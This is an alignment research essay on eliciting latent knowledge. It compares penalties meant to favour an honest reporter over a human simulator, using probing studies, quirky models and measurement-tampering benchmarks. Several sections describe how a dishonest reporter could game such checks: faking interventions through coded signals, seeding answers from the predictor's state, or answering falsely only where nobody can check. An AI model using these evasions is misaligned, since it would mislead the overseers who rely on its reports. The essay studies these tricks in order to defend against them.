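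Suppose the vault evaluates a plan using one video and accepts a risk of up to 7%. With the plain decoder, it will accept this plan three times out of four, even though the plan loses the diamond 30% of the time. It should instead use the world estimate from before frame 1, which gives the risk of the plan itself rather than the risk given the frames the predictor sampled. This works here because any theft is over before frame 1. If the robber strikes during the video, the decoder may have computed little about the theft when it predicts the first frame.

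The 2021 work has an example of each kind of answer. In the vault example, the reporter answers questions about the one world that z describes. In the Game of Life example, the predictor holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, and draws one history only when it has to output an observation. The direct translator adds up the probabilities that this distribution gives to all the histories in which the object is at the place in question.

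### Questions about an earlier moment

Christiano and colleagues argue from simulated time that only the human simulator needs the video beyond the time T that a question is about. This partly holds in a plain decoder. With 100 frames and the same amounts of computation as before, a direct translator asked about the moment of frame 50 could stop after 496 units, while the human simulator would need all 1,000. But people mostly want to know whether the diamond is there at the end, and for that question the direct translator could stop only 4 units earlier.

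Stopping early also makes the direct translator less accurate. In the three-frame example, it could answer "30%" before frame 1, with an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After all three frames, the expected squared error is about 0.05, because a torn screen or an empty pedestal reveals the theft in a quarter of the videos. The direct translator therefore benefits from reading past T unless the penalty is large. A reporter that reads a sampled theft from z gains nothing by reading further, because later frames can't change what the model has already sampled.

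The human simulator can make the same trade. Before frame 1, there is a 25% chance that the footage will show an empty pedestal at some point, and so a 25% chance that a person will conclude the diamond is gone. If the predictor has computed that probability, a human simulator can report it without generating any frames. This is a version of the shortcut in the example of the robber who tampers first, but with a probability instead of a certainty.

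### A generator with no fixed order

Christiano discussed a model that mixes the two orders when he replied to an entrant in the Alignment Research Center's contest for ELK proposals. The entrant had proposed training a second model to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and a person's answer to it, rather than penalizing late variables.

Christiano suggested that this generator might fill in the state of the world and the observations in an order that varied with the situation. It would start by assuming that the person's answer was right, as it always is in training, which implies that nobody would tamper with the camera unnoticed. Sometimes it would generate the tampered observation before the state of the diamond, because the tampering happens first and affects what the robber does next. Once it had generated covert tampering, it would stop assuming that the person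 was right. A wrong answer of "the diamond is safe" could then be consistent with an internal state in which the diamond is gone.

He thought a counterexample of this kind would probably work, but said he had not yet described it formally and that this proposal seemed somewhat harder to defeat than the downstream-variable penalty. The entrant objected that the generator would gain nothing in size or accuracy from such a strategy on training data where people are always right. The exchange doesn't settle what a trained generator would do, but it does point to a reason unrelated to tokens for observations to come first. A robber who waits to see whether the camera is fooled is acting on the observation.

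### Predictors that refine every frame together

Not every video model generates frames in order. A diffusion model starts with random noise in place of the whole image or video and removes some of it at each of many steps. At every step, its network estimates either the clean result or the noise that remains, and each can be worked out from the other:

x̂ = (x − √(1 − a) × n) / √a

Here x is the noisy input, n is the estimated noise, x̂ is the estimated clean result, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the input gets cleaner. The estimate helps determine the input to the next step, so predictions feed into later computation here too.

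All the frames go through each step together, so a reporter asked about frame 1 can't save computation by stopping at frame 1. Information about different moments also mixes. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video diffusion models in which attention covers the whole clip. They added noise to simulated videos of colliding balls and trained linear probes to read each ball's speed after the collision from the activations for frames before it. In the three models, these probes' scores were 80%, 57% and 51% of the scores of probes on the frames after the collision. The speeds before and after the collision were almost unrelated, so the probes weren't just predicting the later speed from the earlier one.

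That doesn't mean the models forecast the collision, because the later frames were already in the input, partly hidden by noise, and attention could have carried the speed back from them. But a reporter that reads only the activations for frame 1 may still get information about frame 3.

A diffusion model could instead have an order across denoising steps, with the scene settled early and its appearance late. The best-known evidence is in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). They generated images with Stable Diffusion v1 in 15 steps and trained linear probes on the activations at each step to predict the outline of the main object in the finished image and the relative distance of everything in it. By step 5, the overlap between the predicted and actual outlines was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.85 by the last step. A person could make out very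 little in the images decoded at those early steps, and a separate model for estimating distance failed on the decoded images until step 11.

Chen and colleagues then edited the activations during the first five steps to move the object. In the finished images, the object's outline had a median overlap of 0.69 with the chosen position, compared with 0.46 for a baseline. Edits at later steps could not effectively move it. The layout is therefore set early, and the rest of the image depends on it.

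This looks like the order the penalty requires, but Chen and colleagues compared the activations with the noisy image. The network's own estimate of the clean image at the same step might already have shown the layout. If so, the world estimate and the predicted observation would have appeared together.

Newer work on video disagrees on this point. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video models backwards from real clips to recover their intermediate states, and trained linear probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Probes on the activations of one model, WAN-1.3B, were right 81% of the time on average, but probes on the compressed video that the models take as their clean data did no better than chance. Unlike the z of the vault's predictor, this compressed video encodes only what the frames show. They concluded that the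 models "know more than they show" and construct the physical information themselves.

In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) argues that such comparisons mostly measure how easily a probe can extract the information. He studied models that generate human movement from a sentence, because they output joint positions from which he could calculate the physics exactly. In the main model, a fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe predicted the balance of the finished movement with an R² of 0.84 from the best layer and 0.72 from the model's clean estimate at that step, where 1 is perfect. With nonlinear probes, tuned equally carefully for both, the clean estimate scored 0.89 and the layer 0.86, and combining the two was no better than using the estimate alone.

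The video result also depends on the probe. Ghorbani applied a fixed nonlinear operation to the compressed video, measuring the size of local changes from frame to frame. A linear probe then picked the impossible clip out of a pair 78% of the time on one of the benchmarks that Esmati and colleagues had used. This figure isn't comparable with their 81%, because choosing between two similar clips is easier than judging one alone. But it shows that the compressed video contained evidence of plausibility that their linear probes had missed.

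He found one clear exception, the rate at which jumping bodies fall. Early in denoising, the main model's layer activations improved the prediction of this rate by about 0.08 in R² over the clean estimate alone. The improvement shrank as denoising continued, and in a model of a different design it was small and unreliable. So for this quantity, the activations are somewhat ahead of the predicted observation for part of the run.

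Elsewhere, a human simulator could read the clean estimate at the same early step at which a direct translator reads the activations, and incur almost the same penalty. The experiments also tested only properties visible in the finished output, such as balance, distance and speed. A clean estimate of footage from behind a flawless screen would show the diamond on its pedestal at every step. These studies did not test whether a diffusion model's activations represent a fact that its output conceals.

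## What a penalty on late reading can mean under each definition

A downstream-variable penalty for a transformer has to be based on something developers can measure. The obvious choice is the layer number. Developers could instead penalize a reporter for reading the directions that the output head uses, or for giving the same answer no matter how the state of the world changes. Or they could redesign the predictor so that it has a world variable for the reporter to read. These penalties depend on different facts about the predictor, and a human simulator can avoid all of them.

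### Charging by layer

Suppose a predictor has 80 layers and we penalize a reporter 1 unit for each layer it relies on. At a single token position, penalizing all upstream computation ranks the layers in the same way. A direct translator reads the world estimate at layer 40, and turning it into an answer adds 5 units, for a total penalty of 45. A human simulator reads the predicted footage at the last layer, and working out what a person would believe adds 3 units, for a total of 83, so the penalty strongly favors the translator.

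But a lens can often read a draft of the output long before the last layer. If a lens that adds 1 unit can read the predicted footage at layer 35, the simulator's total is 35 + 1 + 3 = 39, which is 6 lower than the translator's. The translator's total would be lower only if the lens could not read the footage before layer 42. The simulator can have the lower total even in a predictor that computes its final footage from the world estimate, because the simulator needs only a draft, which the predictor may have computed another way.

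A draft may be wrong, which makes the simulator less accurate. If λ, the weight of the penalty, is 0.001, then a lead of 6 units amounts to 0.006 in the loss. If each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, the simulator loses its lead once the draft causes wrong answers in more than 6 of every 1,000 training episodes. In a vault where the diamond nearly always stays on its pedestal, a draft that always showed it there might be wrong less often than that. Developers could improve the translator's chances by training on many visible thefts.

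This version depends on readability order, but it also counts the computation the reader does. That removes one of the problems with readability, which otherwise leaves out the computation done by a powerful probe.

The penalty also sets the tolerance that settling order left open, though not in a reassuring way. In the earlier example of two estimates that improve together, the world error halved at every layer, while the observation error started at 0.4 and fell by a fifth at every layer. If those errors count directly as answer loss, each layer adds a penalty of λ, and the reporters' own work adds none, then each reporter does best at the layer where its error plus the total penalty is lowest.

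| λ | Direct translator | Human simulator | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Layer 4, total 0.263 | Layer 3, total 0.355 | Direct translator |
| 0.1 | Layer 3, total 0.425 | Layer 0, total 0.400 | Human simulator |
| 0.2 | Layer 2, total 0.650 | Layer 0, total 0.400 | Human simulator |

A heavier penalty favours the human simulator here, because it makes a guess with a low penalty score better than a good estimate. Developers couldn't easily find the right λ by experiment, since they can't measure the world error on thefts that nobody can detect.

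The penalty is also too large for a direct translator when the fact takes many layers to work out, or when translating it takes a lot of computation. When the robber tampers first, a human simulator has a point where it can stop reading, and that point may come before the predictor has any draft of the footage.

### Early reading in quirky models

The best evidence that early reading helps in practice still comes from quirky language models, which answer correctly in prompts that mention Alice and make systematic errors in prompts that mention Bob. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer with nearly the best score, trained probes on Alice's easy questions, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Measured against the truth, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. Their best method reached 0.79, recovering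 75% of the gap between those two scores. With training questions of every difficulty, it recovered 89%.

Before running the experiments, they considered several accounts of what such a model might do. In one, which they called the "Chameleon" hypothesis, the model represents the truth in every context and then adjusts its output to suit the person in the prompt. The penalty assumes almost the same order. The probes' success fits this account, but other results fit it less well.

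Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also failed to track the model's output when Mallen and colleagues applied them to Alice's prompts. This suggests that the model represents something like Bob's answer even when it is about to give Alice's. If so, the wrong answer is more than a late adjustment to the right one, and a reporter could read the wrong answer early too.

Bob's rules also differ in whether they involve the truth. In the five arithmetic sets, Bob expects a first digit that is one too high, so his answer depends on the true result. In other sets he follows a simple cue. To decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never", and to decide whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he checks whether its longitude is above zero. If early reading worked because the model computes the true answer before the wrong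 one, it should work best on arithmetic. The best method recovered between 49% and 88% of the gap on the arithmetic sets, and between 40% and 92% on four of the others. On two more, the truthful and untruthful scores were too close together for the percentage to mean much. The comparison is rough because the sets differ in many other ways, but it shows no sign that early reading works better on arithmetic.

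Mallen and colleagues also edited the activations by reflecting them along a probe's direction, which swaps "true" and "false". In the middle layers, where probes transferred best between contexts, these edits had little effect on Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues point out that the models may not work well with edited activations. Still, the edits don't show that Bob's answers depend on the truth that the probes found.

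The need to read early also depended on how they trained the probe. Two of their methods look for a quantity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, and use labels only to decide which value means "true". Probes trained this way rarely followed the model's output, whichever layer they read, although they recovered only 54% of the gap at the chosen layer. Changing the training method can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the layer.

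Late layers were also useful. Mallen and colleagues combined the outputs of probes from every layer, learned their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions, and flagged departures from it. The detectors built on supervised probes separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94. A penalty on late reading would discourage a reporter from using some of this evidence.

The size of the effect varied with the set-up. On Mistral 7B, average recovery across all methods fell from 63% to 41% when the questions were worded in many different ways, and returned to 61% when a standard format surrounded the varied text. Most of the experiments changed the models' weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's recovery dropped from 76% to 69%, excluding the largest model. More capable base models gave higher recovery, which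 is mildly encouraging.

These results don't establish a general order, since the models learned their errors in fine-tuning and the truth stayed readable up to the last layer. The experiments also rely on the model being truthful wherever people can check. Mallen and colleagues note that a model could instead always use a procedure that gives false answers only where nobody can check. A probe trained on the checkable cases might then detect that procedure at any layer.

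### Predicting measurements that someone has tampered with

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a setup closer to the vault example. Its models learn to predict measurements, some of which are misleading. Unlike the quirky models, which learned to give correct answers in Alice's prompts, these models are not trained to state the truth.

One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs about a vault, a list containing a diamond. A protector and a robber each run some commands, and the program then prints three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and a text description that should mention a diamond. In the trusted examples, all three measurements correctly indicate whether the diamond is still there. In the rest, all three sometimes indicate a diamond when it is gone.

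In one program, the protector makes the shine measurement always return 5, makes the description always mention a diamond, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still look right. A model could predict them without working out what the robber took, because the first two are settled before the robber acts, and a hard object would remain whether the robber took the rock or the diamond. This is the same problem as with the robber who tampers first, but in a program that researchers can run.

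This dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 others for training. About 8,000 of the others are real positives, where the measurements correctly indicate a diamond, and about 2,000 are fake positives, where they wrongly indicate one. Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. A human simulator that relied only on the measurements would score 0.5. Another dataset has stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that has a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive an auditor. About 13% of its 3,825 training examples are fake positives.

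The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but didn't reach the highest possible performance. When Roger and colleagues trained on the true labels, classifying the vault programs was easy. So a model can learn to tell whether the diamond is there, and the difficulty is getting it to learn that from the measurements alone.

This gives little evidence about whether to read early. The task is to turn the predictor into a detector, which may involve changing any of its layers, so a good score doesn't show where the original predictor had represented the diamond. Researchers could test that directly with the programs, though, because they have the true labels. They could train the same kind of probe on every layer, once for the diamond and once for each measurement, and see which becomes readable at the earliest layer.

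Later work has addressed hidden knowledge more than the question of layers. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method for Llama 3 and Mistral models that uses sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many rarely active features. It lists quirky models among its benchmarks, but describes them as a set of 1,200 factual questions, which doesn't match the 12 sets that Mallen and colleagues made. It measures accuracy, detection, false alarms and consistency between paraphrases, so its results don't compare early reading with late.

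*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report information the model has, instead of using an external reader. The persona presumably uses all the model's layers to answer. If so, a penalty based on layer would be the same for an honest persona and a dishonest one.

### Charging for the output head's directions

Developers could let a reporter read any layer and charge for what it reads there. The predicted observation leaves the model through the output head, so the charge could depend on how far the reporter reads along the directions that the head uses. Let u₁, …, uₖ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the head's directions, and let the reporter read along a direction v, also of length 1:

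charge = (v · u₁)² + … + (v · uₖ)²

The penalty is 0 if v is perpendicular to every direction the head reads and 1 if v lies entirely in their span. This version doesn't require an order between layers, but it does require that the world estimate and the predicted observation lie along different directions, and that the predicted observation keep the same directions from layer to layer.

Developers would have to select a few output tokens for the penalty to cover. A language model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the directions for all the tokens together normally span the whole stream. If the penalty covered all of them, every reading would receive a penalty of 1.

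Suppose the predictor stores its three beliefs about the vault (safe, visibly stolen, stolen with tampering) along three perpendicular directions. The head reads the sum of the first and third to predict "diamond image" and the second to predict "empty pedestal". A human simulator can read the second direction, which incurs a penalty of 1. A direct translator that reads the first incurs a penalty of 0.5, because the belief that the diamond is safe also makes an image of it more likely.

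The translator could avoid the penalty by reading the difference between the first and third beliefs. But that difference is 0 both when the robber has certainly taken the diamond in plain view and when the diamond is equally likely to be safe or secretly stolen. To tell these cases apart, the translator needs information about visible theft, which the output head also needs.

In other cases, an honest reporter could receive the full penalty. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it with sparse autoencoders and also with the logit lens, which reads an activation with the model's own output head. A reporter that used the logit lens to reveal the word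 would be honest, but it would be reading exactly the directions that this penalty penalizes.

A human simulator can read a preliminary prediction of the footage from a middle layer, which may encode it differently from the last layer. If the middle layer's directions are nearly perpendicular to those the output head reads, the penalty for reading them is almost zero.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalising the reporter whenever a second model, the reconstructor, could predict the footage from the activations that the reporter reads. This would catch a reporter that reads a draft of the forecast, even if the draft is in an unfamiliar code. But a complete world estimate also determines the forecast, so the reconstructor does better the more of that estimate an honest reporter reads, and the honest reporter is penalised too.

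Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter saw it. The compressed version would have to contain the answers to many questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. The Center objected that a compressor could simulate what a person would believe and store only those beliefs. The beliefs would take less space than anything a direct translator could use, because they leave out all the information that means nothing to people. This kind of compression may not be feasible, since the simplest method involves listing every possible world. The Center expected that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate a person in others.

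Hiding activations at random is even simpler and would produce many different reporters, some of which might be honest. Suppose a direct translator needs 100 particular activations, a human simulator needs 5 others, and each activation has a 99% chance of staying visible. Translation is then possible in about 37% of cases and simulation in about 95%. Only about 2% of cases allow translation but not simulation, while about 60% allow simulation but not translation.

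### Charging for ignoring the world

When two worlds produce the same footage but differ in the fact in question, a direct translator gives different answers about them, while a human simulator has to give the same answer. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answer stays the same when the state of the world changes and the predicted observation doesn't. This penalty needs only the information order, in which the world estimate is finer than the predicted observation, so the predictor could compute the two in either order or at the same time.

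One entrant in the contest suggested a way to measure this with gradients. Let g be the gradient of the reporter's answer with respect to the predictor's state, and let g′ be what remains of g after removing every direction that would change the predicted observation. Then:

penalty = (length of g) / (length of g′)

With the three beliefs as coordinates, the chance of a diamond image changes along (1, 0, 1). A human simulator that reports this chance has g = (1, 0, 1), so g′ = 0 and its penalty is infinite. A direct translator that reports the chance that the diamond is safe has g = (1, 0, 0) and g′ = (0.5, 0, −0.5), so its penalty is about 1.4.

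That separation is clear, but it disappears if the forecast covers a longer time. In the earlier example, the tampering had a 10% chance of failing each hour, so the chance of a diamond image an hour from now changes along (1, 0, 0.9). A linear combination of this and (1, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 0), which is what the direct translator reads, so its penalty becomes infinite too. To keep the separation, developers would have to hold fixed what a person sees in one predicted video, rather than the whole forecast.

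A human simulator can also get a good score dishonestly. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that it could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the worlds a person would think consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state without tracking anything in the vault. This would raise its training loss only slightly, because people label only the questions they are confident about, and nearly all the worlds they consider give the same answer to those. The questions they are unsure about would have no labels to reveal the problem.

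A related proposal penalises a reporter for changing its answer too much when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might put up a screen in 1 second, then in half a second, and keep getting faster until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the camera. A direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator reports a theft nine times and then switches to "the diamond is safe". But the proposal works only if small changes in the world are small changes in the predictor's state. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

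### Letting the reporter define an intervention

Abram Demski won a prize in the contest for a more active version, in which the reporter helps to edit the predictor. In *ELK Thought Dump*, he presents his ideas as "threads for further research" and not as a finished method. In the Center's summary, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Take an episode and let a person question the reporter about it.
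2. Choose a different answer to one of the questions, at random or at the person's suggestion.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
4. Rerun everything in the predictor that depends on the changed state.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and let the person judge whether the answers are plausible.

For example, the person could take an episode where nobody enters the vault and ask for a change that makes the reporter output that the diamond is gone, while the predicted footage stays the same. A human simulator that answers only from the footage can't satisfy both requests. This approach is attractive because the person would have set up the concealed theft and so would know what should be true in the new state, whereas people can't label a concealed theft in real footage.

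This version needs causal-effect order as well as the information order. Suppose the person asks instead for a theft in plain view. In network A, which computes the footage from the world estimate, changing the world estimate changes the footage to match. In a predictor that computes the two separately, or in the reverse order, the same change would leave the footage showing the diamond on its pedestal. The direct translator would then report a theft in plain view that the footage didn't show, and the person would mark the translator down. The same could happen if later layers undid the change.

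The Center raised two objections, both about predictors that store facts wherever there is room. In such a predictor, the reporter's answers don't each depend on a fixed set of variables, which makes the procedure much harder. It is also unclear what a minimal edit would be.

The other objection is that a reporter could fake the intervention. It could monitor one fixed part of the predictor, which the Center calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message specifying the change the person asked for, and answers like someone who had seen the footage and knew about that change. Suppose an honest edit would alter 500 activations and a message only 3. The procedure looks for the smallest change, so it would choose the message, and the answers would pass the person's checks.

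Developers might try to erase such messages by adding noise to the edited state. The reporter could then repeat the message in many places, and enough noise to erase it might also disturb the world estimate that a direct translator reads. Also penalising large edits would limit the repetition, but it wouldn't help much in a predictor where an honest edit has to be large too.

### Building the order into the predictor

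The remaining option is to train a predictor that has the right order by design. A first network f turns the input into a world variable s, and an observation head computes the footage from s alone:

s = f(earlier footage, actions)

o = head(s)

The reporter can read s without penalty but is penalized for reading anything computed later. The dependence order between s and o is now certain. The Game of Life predictor that Christiano and colleagues describe has this form, because it computes a distribution over histories of the grid before its head counts any cells.

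An ordinary transformer would need substantial changes. The residual stream and attention would have to be prevented from carrying the input past s, because otherwise the head could predict the footage without using the world variable. If the model generates one frame at a time, each new frame would have to go back in through f. Developers would have to train this model specially, so they couldn't apply the method to a predictor they already had. The restriction might also make the model's predictions worse, and a developer whose competitors didn't use it would be tempted to drop it.

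The design also determines where s is but not what it contains. The training loss measures errors in the footage, so s could be a compressed draft of the footage. A direct translator would then have nothing to translate, and reading further wouldn't help.

Even with a good world variable, a human simulator can apply the head itself. In the Game of Life example, it goes through the histories in the predictor's distribution, works out the counts each would produce, and then reasons from the counts as a person would. Christiano and colleagues assume that working out the counts takes very little computation, so putting the world first adds little to the simulator's total. Whether the simulator beats the direct translator depends on the rest of the computation each one does, and the direct translator's matching of large patterns of cells can take longer than the simulator's reasoning from coarse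 counts.

The penalty favors the direct translator only if the head is long enough. Suppose the 80-layer predictor has 60 layers in f and 20 in the head. Reading s adds no penalty, so with the same penalties as before for the reporters' own work, the direct translator's total is 5 and the total for a simulator that runs the full head is 20 + 3 = 23. If the head has only 2 layers, both totals are 5. Developers would therefore want a long head. But a long head could work out what is happening in the vault by itself, so f could pass the input along almost unchanged. The world estimate would then be in the part of the predictor that the reporter is penalized for reading.

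Another group of contest entrants wanted to change the predictor's training so that its state had to make sense in human terms. Partway through its computation, the predictor would pass its state to the reporter, which would translate it into a person's model of the world. Another AI system would draw conclusions within that model, and the reporter would translate those conclusions back for the predictor to use. A human simulator would be little help, because the predictor would already have done all the computation needed to simulate the person.

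The Center's counterexample is that the predictor could get useful work done through a false description. If the predictor needed the result of a difficult calculation, the reporter could describe a room with a computer in the corner running that calculation, and make what happens next depend on the result. The other system would then work on the calculation, which would be very useful to the predictor even though the description had almost nothing to do with the real vault.

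The table sets out the versions, with Demski's proposal in a row of its own.

| What the penalty charges for | What it relies on | When it charges a direct translator too much | How a human simulator can still score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer number or upstream computation | The world estimate being cheaper to read than the predicted observation | The fact takes many layers to work out, or translation is expensive | Read an early draft of the footage, or stop at the tampering |
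| Reading along the output head's directions | Separate directions that stay the same across layers | The fact lies along directions the head uses, as the secret word did | Read a draft in a middle layer's code |
| Insensitivity to the world when the predicted observation is fixed | The world estimate being finer than the predicted observation | The forecast determines the world estimate | Use the predictor's state as a random seed |
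| Implausible answers after an intervention | Edits to the world estimate changing the predicted observation | The predictor computes the two separately or in reverse | Read the requested change from a coded signal |
| Reading past a built-in world variable | The world estimate being in that variable | The variable holds only a draft of the footage | Apply the observation head, or a cheap copy of it, to the variable |
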